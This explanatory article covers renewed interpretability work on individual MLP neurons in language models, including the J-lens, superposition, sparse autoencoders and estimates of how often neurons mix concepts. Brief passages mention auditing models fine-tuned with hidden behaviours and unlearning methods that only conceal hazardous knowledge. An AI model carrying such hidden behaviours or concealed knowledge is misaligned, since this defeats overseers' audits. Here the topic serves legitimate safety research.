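# Returning to individual neurons in language-model interpretability: the Anthropic Fellows Program posts of November 2026

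## What a neuron is and why researchers stopped studying neurons one by one

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by splitting the network into small parts and working out what each part does. In a language model, the most obvious small part is the neuron, a unit that produces one number for every word or word fragment the model processes. Researchers started by studying neurons, but between 2020 and 2023 much of the field gave them up because so many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. These researchers began training second networks to extract cleaner parts, though several groups returned to studying neurons in 2026.

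On 23 November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap published two companion posts on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog about returning to the study of individual neurons. The byline lists both at Anthropic, and a note on Shone's name alone credits the Anthropic Fellows Program. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) answers three long-standing objections to studying neurons one at a time. Shone and Dunlap mainly use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a vector inside the model into the words that the vector makes the model more likely to say. They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model's layers. They also find that facts depend on many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent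 concepts related to the fact.

In the other post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons for safety tasks in models whose parameters anyone can download. At detecting harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually fell short of classifiers that had learned from labeled examples. Steering a model's behavior with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models given extra training. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead.

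### The residual stream, the MLP layer and the neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. At each token position it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. The stream starts as a representation of the token and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks read the stream and add their result to it, so at the end the stream is the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added. The model uses that sum to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary.

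Neurons live in the MLP block, which does its work in two steps. It first multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers and passes each number through a nonlinear function. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and the value of the entry on a given token is the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, put it about as plainly as one can: a neuron is one unit that takes inputs from several others and puts out a single number. A second matrix, the down projection, then shrinks the long list back to the width of the stream. Multiplying by a matrix amounts to taking a weighted sum of its columns, so the whole contribution of the block is

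MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where x is the vector coming in, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i on this token, and wᵢ is the column of the down projection that belongs to neuron i. That column is the neuron's output vector. Training fixes it. From one token to the next only the activation changes, so a neuron can add more or less of its vector, or none, but it can never add a different one.

It can, however, add the vector backwards. Older models often use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a ReLU neuron is therefore either off or positive. Many recent models use gated neurons, which take two readings of the stream and multiply them:

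aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

The vectors gᵢ and uᵢ are fixed, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative numbers to nearly zero. The first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open and the second factor is negative, the activation is negative, and the neuron adds −wᵢ scaled by the size of the activation. So one neuron can have two different effects, depending on the sign of its activation.

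Researchers single out neurons rather than, say, the individual numbers in the residual stream because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes neurons natural units of the computation, so an individual neuron might mean something. There is little reason to expect the same of the 57th number in the stream, since one could rotate the stream's axes, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and end up with essentially the same model.

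### Polysemanticity and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that neuron fire learns very little about what the model is doing.

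Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity observed in neurons. It assumes that a model represents features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in Arabic script", and that each feature has its own direction in the space of neuron activations. A space of n dimensions can contain only n directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. By using these nearly perpendicular directions, a network can store more features than it has neurons. Activating one feature then also slightly activates its neighbors, but this interference stays small as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at the same time.

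The smallest example has three features and two neurons. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 in a plane whose two axes are the neurons, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's arrow, with negative results replaced by zero. If only the first feature is present, the activation vector is the first arrow. The first feature then reads 1 and the other two read −½, which becomes 0, so recovery is perfect. If the first two features occur together, each reads ½ instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. Neither neuron represents a single feature, because however the arrows are rotated, one neuron is nonzero for all three features and the other for at least two.

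Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, a network has two features and two neurons, and the features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere with each other. Another possibility is that the model does not represent a feature as a direction at all.

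Bricken and colleagues found a further case when they tried to train models without superposition. They made activations so sparse that in some models only one neuron was active at a time. This ruled out superposition, because a feature could no longer be a combination of neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with a small calculation. Suppose exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, is present at a time, all equally often, and each calls for a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right every time and has to guess among three tokens in the other three quarters of cases. Its average loss (the penalty that training reduces, here the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and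 B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. They concluded that training on this kind of loss will generally produce models that represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer features cleanly.

A polysemantic neuron by itself is therefore weak evidence for superposition. Still, much of the argument for no longer studying individual neurons relied on superposition.

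### From neurons to trained dictionaries

Neurons were the first parts of deep networks that anyone interpreted. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) list papers from 2012 to 2021 that found neurons closely matching recognizable concepts. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned this work into a research program with three claims: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect those features, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. *Zoom In* also gave the field its founding example of superposition, an InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons.

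Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, rejects the original reading of it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of October 2026. On that reading, the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons, and later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination and that, to Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure. The essay also revisits InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neuron had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with later architectural improvements, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. "Easy to interpret" is a judgment call, and an image classifier is very different from a language model. Still, it is awkward for the superposition account that one of the discoverers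 of its first example no longer supports it.

Nobody was making that case in 2020, and theoretical work supported the opposite view. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small artificial networks. By Bricken and colleagues' account, it showed that superposition can arise naturally in training if the useful features are sparse in the data. It also set out three options: build models without superposition, find the hidden features afterwards with dictionary learning, or combine the two. Building models without superposition led to the muddled neurons described above, which left dictionary learning as the remaining option.

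In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) made another large attempt to study individual neurons, using GPT-4 for the labeling that people had done by hand. GPT-4 receives passages with a neuron's activations on them and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A model then predicts the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. The score measures how closely the predicted activations track the real ones.

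The team ran this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. OpenAI's summary, under the same title, reports that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Most of those neurons were not very interesting. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the count as 5,203.

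Even explanations with good scores did poorly in further tests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron fires on all the text that fits its explanation and on no other text. The second intervened on the neuron to see whether it carries the concept in the model's computation. The most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second.

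It is hard to say how much of the problem lies in the neurons themselves, because a low score can come from an incoherent neuron or from a poor explainer. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did. The explanations also described only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and a description of when it activates doesn't show which.

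By then, dictionary learning had a practical form, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that takes in a vector x of the model's activations and learns to rebuild it as a sum of a few learned features, x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ, where b is a constant, each dᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ, and the penalty drives most of them to zero on any given token. A transcoder also has a wide, mostly inactive hidden layer, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that researchers can study the transcoder in place of the layer. Both tools give researchers a trained approximation of the model to study. Whether that is still worth doing is now in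 dispute, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

In October 2023 the case for SAEs looked strong. Bricken and colleagues trained them on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, another to DNA sequences and another to Hebrew. None of these corresponded to a neuron. They found no neuron with the main block of Hebrew characters among its top examples, so a researcher who studied the model neuron by neuron would have seen no sign that it treated Hebrew specially.

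They then compared typical features with typical neurons. One author scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which, using a 14-point rubric for confidence in the interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens the unit made more likely. The median feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form even a hypothesis about it. The gap was smaller in an automated test, in which Claude read an explanation of a feature or neuron and guessed which tokens that unit promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

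The 0 out of 14 became one of the numbers people remember from that period, but it comes from one rater and one very small model. It also depends on how examples were sampled. Bricken and colleagues drew them evenly from the whole range of a unit's activations, including weak ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if you look only at their strongest examples. That concern is reasonable, but this sampling counts a neuron's weak responses as much as its strong ones, and the weak ones may matter much less to what the model does.

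The SAE did not give a complete account either. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, they recovered 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides, though they cautioned readers against relying too heavily on that figure. SAEs still soon became a standard tool. Fully decomposing models remained the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team until the past year, when the team shifted towards work with more immediate uses in safety (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

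### The three objections

Shone and Dunlap write that most interpretability tools today use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in ordinary language. They say few tools use neurons because of three observations about how language models work.

**Neurons fire on unrelated inputs.** This is called polysemanticity. Shone and Dunlap group it with two related complaints, that automated explanations of neurons often fit poorly and that a neuron's explanation can change with the dataset used to find it. If superposition is the cause, individual neurons would be uninterpretable, because the meaning would be in combinations of neurons and a label on any single one would describe a fragment of several features. A monitor that watched such a neuron for signs of bomb-making, for example, would also raise alarms on the other inputs the neuron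 responds to, and switching the neuron off would damage unrelated abilities. The one-neuron calculation shows that the inference from polysemanticity to superposition is open to doubt, but the monitor would raise false alarms whatever the cause.

**Representations change from layer to layer.** Shone and Dunlap cite four papers from 2023 to 2025 in which this appears to happen. All layers add to the same residual stream, but a given direction in it may not mean the same thing in early and late layers. If it does not, two neurons in different layers could have nearly identical output vectors and contribute different concepts, or very different vectors and contribute the same one. A researcher would then need a separate translation for each layer to trace even a short chain of neurons through the model, and large models have dozens of layers.

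**Facts are spread over many neurons.** Studies of fact recall examine how a model completes a sentence like "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". No single neuron seems to hold the answer. Many neurons each make "Paris" a little more likely, and their effects add up. If models store facts this way, explaining one answer means accounting for many small contributions, any of which might look meaningless alone. Facts would also be hard to remove or edit. With one neuron switched off, the model would still output "Paris". Removing the fact would require finding most of the neurons involved, and changing them would disrupt whatever else they do.

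## Reading a neuron by what it adds to the model's output

Most of the evidence that neurons are polysemantic concerns the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap also look at what the neuron contributes to the model's output when it fires. The same contribution can be appropriate in two unrelated passages, so a neuron that fires on both may have a single function.

A gated neuron contributes a × w, where w is its output vector and a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) is its activation. The SiLU function is SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

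Suppose that on one token, g · x = 3 and u · x = −2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron adds −5.7w. On another token, u · x is still −2, but g · x = −5. SiLU(−5) is about −0.03, so the gate is nearly shut. The activation is about 0.07, and the neuron adds almost nothing.

The small remainder has the opposite sign, which matters more when the gate is only slightly negative. SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, when its input is about −1.3. With u · x = −2, the activation would be about +0.56. The same neuron can therefore add a lot of −w in some contexts and a little w in others, so a researcher has to know which sign occurs with the gate open to decide which vector to interpret. Strong activations of either sign can matter. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations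 are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream at a strength they choose. A neuron also adds a vector, w, but training has fixed the vector, and the context sets its strength and sign. Shone and Dunlap therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A neuron's effects are much easier to list than its inputs, because any amount of text might activate it but its output has only two directions to interpret, w and −w. Each direction is still a list of several thousand numbers, so researchers need a way to turn it into something readable.

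### From a vector to a list of words

A transformer's last step is to normalize the residual stream and multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every token. The logit lens, the simplest way to interpret a vector from an earlier layer, applies this last step directly to that vector. For an output vector w, that means computing W_U w and listing the tokens with the highest scores.

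The logit lens leaves out any changes the remaining layers would make to the vector. This is a fair approximation near the end of the model. In earlier layers, a vector may have little to do with the word "spider" in the final coordinates, yet later layers may turn it into one that strongly promotes the word. The logit lens then produces gibberish.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the J-lens to account for what those later layers do. They start by asking what would happen if someone added a tiny vector δ to the stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The change would pass through the rest of the model and alter the final stream at that position and at later ones. For a small enough δ, the change at a later position t′ is approximately

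(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) × δ

where h is the residual stream. The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a square table of numbers. Row i, column j tells you how much the i-th number in the final stream changes for each unit of change in the j-th number at layer ℓ.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the usual effect of a vector with whatever effect it happens to have in that sentence. To isolate the usual effect, Gurnee and colleagues average the table over source positions, over the same and all later target positions, and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each:

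J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

They then apply the model's own normalization and unembedding to get the lens:

lens(v) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ v))

Gurnee and colleagues mostly apply this to the whole residual stream, to find which concepts are present at some point in a text. When the formula is used to interpret a neuron, v is the neuron's output vector or its negative. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

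A made-up example with two numbers in the stream and two tokens in the vocabulary shows how the logit lens and the J-lens can disagree. The unembedding row for "Paris" is (1, 0), the row for "John" is (0, 1), and the example leaves out normalization. If a neuron adds (5.7, 0), the logit lens gives "Paris" a score of 5.7 and "John" a score of 0. If the later layers, on average, move whatever is in the first slot to the second, J_ℓ turns (5.7, 0) into (0, 5.7), and the J-lens gives "John" 5.7 and "Paris" 0. If the later layers really behave this way, the logit lens gives the wrong word the higher score.

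The formula also shows why the sign of the activation matters. In a model such as Llama, doubling v leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, but replacing v with −v reverses it, so the tokens that −w promotes most are the ones that w suppresses most.

The other big difference is that the J-lens counts effects on later tokens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, illustrates this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves basketball when it processes "Jordan", but "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word, so a method that measures effects only on the next token will tend to miss it. The reviewer points out that J-lens variants restricted to one token position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' measurements, so most of the measured advantage seems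 to come from including future tokens.

### How well the J-lens works on whole activations

Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on six sets of prompts, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each prompt requires the model to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets, modestly on two and substantially on four. On multi-step questions, removing a concept's J-lens direction from the stream changed the model's output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens direction.

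They made the same comparison with the tuned lens, an older method that trains a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final prediction. The tuned lens predicts the next token better than either of the others, which is a problem if you want to know what the model is computing along the way. On one question where the answer was "red" and the unstated intermediate step was Mars, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from about 38% of the way through the model. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". A trained translation can use anything that correlates with the eventual answer, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of a small change to the vector.

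*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies both lenses to the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words like "legs" and "claws" rank above it.

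A plausible word list could still be a coincidence, particularly when the reader already knows the answer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped concepts inside the model. In a similar question about spiders, they replaced the stream's component along the J-lens direction for "spider" with one along the direction for "ant", and Claude changed its answer from 8 to 6. *J-Space* reports that, across a larger set of swaps, the model gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The directions are clearly involved in the computation but capture only part of it.

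### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap illustrate their approach with neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The neuron adds "John" to the model's output both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel.

This is hard to see from the inputs alone. Choi and colleagues (2024) automatically generated descriptions of what activates Llama's neurons, and their description of this neuron does not mention John. A reader looking for a shared topic in passages about computer security and the New Testament would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

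The sign could also mislead a reader. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds −w. If a researcher ran the lens on w itself, the top of the list would contain tokens that the neuron suppresses when strongly active, and "John" would be near the bottom.

This example depends less on the J-lens in particular than on examining the neuron's output vector and giving it the right sign. The logit lens would probably have found "John" as well, because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers of the models they studied.

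Whether the neuron has one meaning is also debatable. The apostle and the password cracker have little in common except their name. The neuron contributes to two concepts if a concept is a person or thing in the world, but to only one if a concept is a word the model is about to produce. More generally, Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept. Using a lens that labels everything with tokens will tend to produce a count of one, because two senses of the same word get the same label. This matters for any estimate of how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once.

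The output description is more useful to a researcher tracing how Llama arrives at "John", but it doesn't prevent false alarms in a monitor, because the neuron still fires on both topics. Shone and Dunlap therefore choose neurons for safety tasks using the passages that activate each neuron most and its automated description, along with its J-lens readout. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search makes the selection.

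### What the J-lens misses

"John" is an easy case because it is a single token. The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary and none for words or phrases made of several tokens. On a text about blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues got the fragments "black" and "ext", and for photosynthesis they got "phot". A reader has to guess which word or phrase a fragment comes from, and if the idea has no short name, there may be no useful fragment.

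The researchers tried to fix this with a "template lens". Claude writes short passages that each lead up to a given word, and the researchers average the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. After statistical correction, this average gives a direction for the whole word. The template lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. But it needs a list of words in advance and a few hundred runs of the model per word, and like the tuned lens it sometimes gives the answer too early.

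Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, found the same limit when working in the other direction, using the J-lens to build steering vectors from a few words related to the desired behavior. In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, this worked well for simple behaviors, such as answering in capital letters, but was brittle for complex behaviors that a few words could not clearly express.

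A larger limitation is that J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to find it. If Llama is similar, the J-lens is of little use for about a third of its neurons. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to the researchers who built the method.

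Many neurons may also do work that has no natural description in words. Gurnee and colleagues found that a few J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the residual stream. They also applied the lens to features from sparse autoencoders. One feature tracked the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another tracked the variable in a loop that counts down. The top words for these features had nothing to do with their apparent roles. A neuron's output vector with a similar role would presumably get a similarly useless list, and a careless reader might still find a theme in it.

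Averaging can also cause errors. If a vector promotes a token in one kind of context and suppresses it equally in another, the average effect is zero and the lens misses both effects. Another limitation is that the Jacobian describes only the effect of a very small change, while a strongly active neuron may make a large one.

Elie's *J-space, open models* reports that the average also hides a difference between effects on nearby tokens and effects on distant ones. In six open models, at most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect reached the next token, and in the deepest layers only 3–6% did. Two fits of the lens on the same model agreed almost perfectly, but the result changed with the kind of text used for averaging. Elie is not an expert in the field and had an AI agent run most of the experiments and write most of the article, so these numbers deserve some caution.

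*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is enthusiastic about the method but predicts that it will miss important things and produce many false positives. The reviewer considers the lens mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then need to check in other ways. The reviewer also expects the errors to do more damage when researchers use the directions to change a model than when they only read them. The review reports a successful replication of the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, which matters because Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude models that outsiders cannot inspect.

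The reviewer also likes how little compute the method needs. Fitting the lens takes one backward pass through the model per prompt for each number in the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat both older lenses. After that, interpreting a neuron takes a couple of matrix multiplications. A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, and researchers still have to work out what its features mean.

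### Evidence from the weights and from pushing neurons

These tests mostly concern the residual stream as a whole, which is a different kind of object from an individual neuron's output vector. Gurnee and colleagues do have some evidence about neurons, from comparing the model's weights directly without running text through it.

For each neuron, they looked for the closest match to its weight vector in a pool that was half J-lens directions and half neuron weights from adjacent layers. By chance, 50% of the matches would be J-lens directions. The actual share was about 15% in the early layers and 60–65% in the middle ones. They also compared neurons with six equal-sized groups of sparse autoencoder features, sorted by how sharply the J-lens picks out a few words for each feature. In the early part of the middle layers, up to 42% of neurons had input weights that best matched the most word-like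 group, against 6% for the least word-like. The output weights showed the same pattern, most strongly in later layers. Many neurons therefore seem to respond to directions that correspond to words, and many also add to such directions.

Another measurement weakens the case for treating one output vector as one concept. Gurnee and colleagues passed various directions through the next MLP block and measured how strongly it responded. In the middle layers, the block responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens directions as to random ones, but its response to single neurons' output vectors was about the same as to random directions. So a neuron may push the stream partly towards "John" without the next layer being especially sensitive to its output vector. Perhaps several neurons have to push the same way before later layers respond much. The measurement is crude, since it tests each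 direction in isolation and an MLP block's response depends on everything else in the stream, but it is a reason not to take a readout as proof of a neuron's effect.

One can also skip the lens, add a neuron's output vector w to the stream, and look at what the model writes. *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue, does this for all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B. For each neuron, it adds w in one run and −w in another while the model answers the question "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. When w was added for neuron 271 in layer 7, the model answered "I am a smallpox virus." The J-lens tends to produce noise in early layers like this one (the model has 36), so this approach can produce readable results where the lens fails.

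But the catalogue bypasses the gate, so its replies show what a vector can do, not what the neuron normally does. The added vector is between half and 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream at that layer, which is probably far more than one neuron normally contributes. The catalogue also relies on a single question and on labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 that no human has checked. With strong pushes, about a third of replies change when the same runs are grouped into different batches. The clear personas are more stable, and 536 of 580 appeared again when the project reran them in three different groupings.

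The strength of a push may affect which behavior it produces, as well as how obvious that behavior is. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that produces four different behaviors at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated task when added together. If neurons worked like this, no fixed list of words could describe w, because 0.5w and 5.7w might do different things, and the effect would also depend on which other neurons were active. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the result does not show that ordinary output vectors do. If they did, the J-lens could not detect it, because it ranks the same tokens first for 0.5w as for 5.7w.

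## Counting how often one neuron carries unrelated meanings

The "John" neuron is one of 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. To learn whether it is typical, researchers have to sample many neurons and classify what each one does. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Two Goodfire studies also report that most neurons are fairly clean, but they count different things, so the percentages can't be compared directly.

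### What the 1% counts

A neuron can have unrelated meanings in more than one way. The "John" neuron fires on unrelated passages but contributes the same word to both. Another neuron might add w on one topic and −w on another, so it has two meanings but adds only one at a time. Shone and Dunlap's 1% covers only contributions that contain two unrelated concepts, where the neuron can't add one without the other, so it excludes both of these cases.

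Under superposition, you would expect that kind of mixing. Suppose a neuron's output vector is w = v + t, where v is the model's direction for "violin" and t is its direction for "tax". When the neuron fires on a text about an orchestra, it adds some of v, which is useful, and the same amount of t, which isn't. Other neurons then have to cancel the "tax" part, or later layers have to work despite it. If models routinely combined concepts in neurons this way, a sample of contributions should contain many mixtures. A rate of 1% suggests that they are uncommon.

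That inference is strongest for neurons whose J-lens word lists are readable. If a vector contains two strong concepts, both should appear near the top of the list. But a vector that weakly combined fifty concepts would probably give a list with no theme, so someone looking for two concepts wouldn't find them. A vector that combined "violin" with something no word names, such as a position in a line of text, might look like it came from a neuron that represents only "violin".

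Shone and Dunlap give the rate as a share of sampled cases but also sum up the finding as "few neurons", so the rate could refer to firings or to neurons. If 1% of Llama's neurons mixed unrelated concepts, that would be about 4,600 neurons, or 143 per layer. If 1% of firings were mixtures and we counted the 64 most active neurons in each layer, about 20 of the 2,048 strong firings on every token would be mixtures. The two rates could differ a lot, because a neuron that mixes concepts might fire constantly or hardly ever. On either reading, a researcher tracing how the model reached an answer would mostly find neurons that add one thing.

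This answers only part of the original objection. Shone and Dunlap don't dispute that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but they argue that a neuron's contribution is readable despite this. Switching off the "John" neuron could still affect the model's answers on both topics.

A harder case is a neuron whose contribution makes sense only in combination with others. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three relevant neurons in layer 22. One fires on "red" but also on "transparent", "display" and "redirect". Another fires on color words in general, and the third on words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of them is specific to "red". Ablations suggested that the "red"/"transparent" neuron and the color neuron together push the model towards "red". Shabalin and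 Piotrowski call this weak evidence, and it comes from a single prompt, but it is much closer to what superposition predicts than the "John" example is. A count of neurons that add two unrelated concepts could easily miss it.

### One main job per pole

Cammarata counts what neurons detect as well as what they contribute, which is closer to the original complaint. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do a single main job, though many of these also have minor, related offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. By the most generous measure in OpenAI's 2023 project, 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to both better tools and more modern models, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

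A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. The reason for splitting them comes from the formula for a gated neuron. When the gate is well open, SiLU(g · x) is close to g · x, and the activation is approximately

(g · x)(u · x) = ¼[((g + u) · x)² − ((g − u) · x)²]

The activation is therefore positive when the input lies more along g + u and negative when it lies more along g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that these two directions are roughly at right angles in the models they surveyed, and that strong activations of each sign are about equally common. There is little reason to expect the inputs that produce positive activations to be related to those that produce negative ones.

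Under this rule, a neuron that fires positively on tax law and negatively on violins counts as two poles with one main meaning each, rather than one neuron with two unrelated meanings. That seems fair, because anyone who reads an activation can see its sign. But it gives a higher percentage than counting by neuron would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a rate of 90% by pole would mean that 81% of neurons had one main meaning at each pole.

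Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training and those offshoots grow their own. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

Researchers can test recursive generalization against superposition. If a neuron generalizes recursively, each new input should be close to something it already detected, whereas under superposition almost any concepts that rarely occur together could share a neuron. Cammarata retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with its original architecture, tracked the least legible neurons, and found that they began detecting inputs similar to those they already detected.

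A chain of small steps is much more helpful than an arbitrary jumble for explaining why a model works as it does, but a monitor would raise just as many false alarms either way. A long enough chain can also connect almost any two things, so the account is more convincing when someone has observed the steps during training than when someone has reconstructed them afterwards.

### Modes and description tests

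Tigges and colleagues mainly ask what computation a neuron takes part in, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. For a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they trace which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output, then cluster these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest have a few modes. One neuron, for example, has a main Colorado mode and a rare tornado mode.

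Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit assumes that the model uses different upstream circuits when different concepts activate the neuron. *DUNE* (2026) states this assumption for a related method that separates the concepts in polysemantic units. It is plausible, but the number of modes can still be lower or higher than the number of meanings. If an earlier neuron already responds to two unrelated things, both could arrive by the same route and look like one mode. A word and its translation might arrive by different routes and look like two.

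Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in plain language. In one of three tests of the descriptions, a judge model that saw only the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

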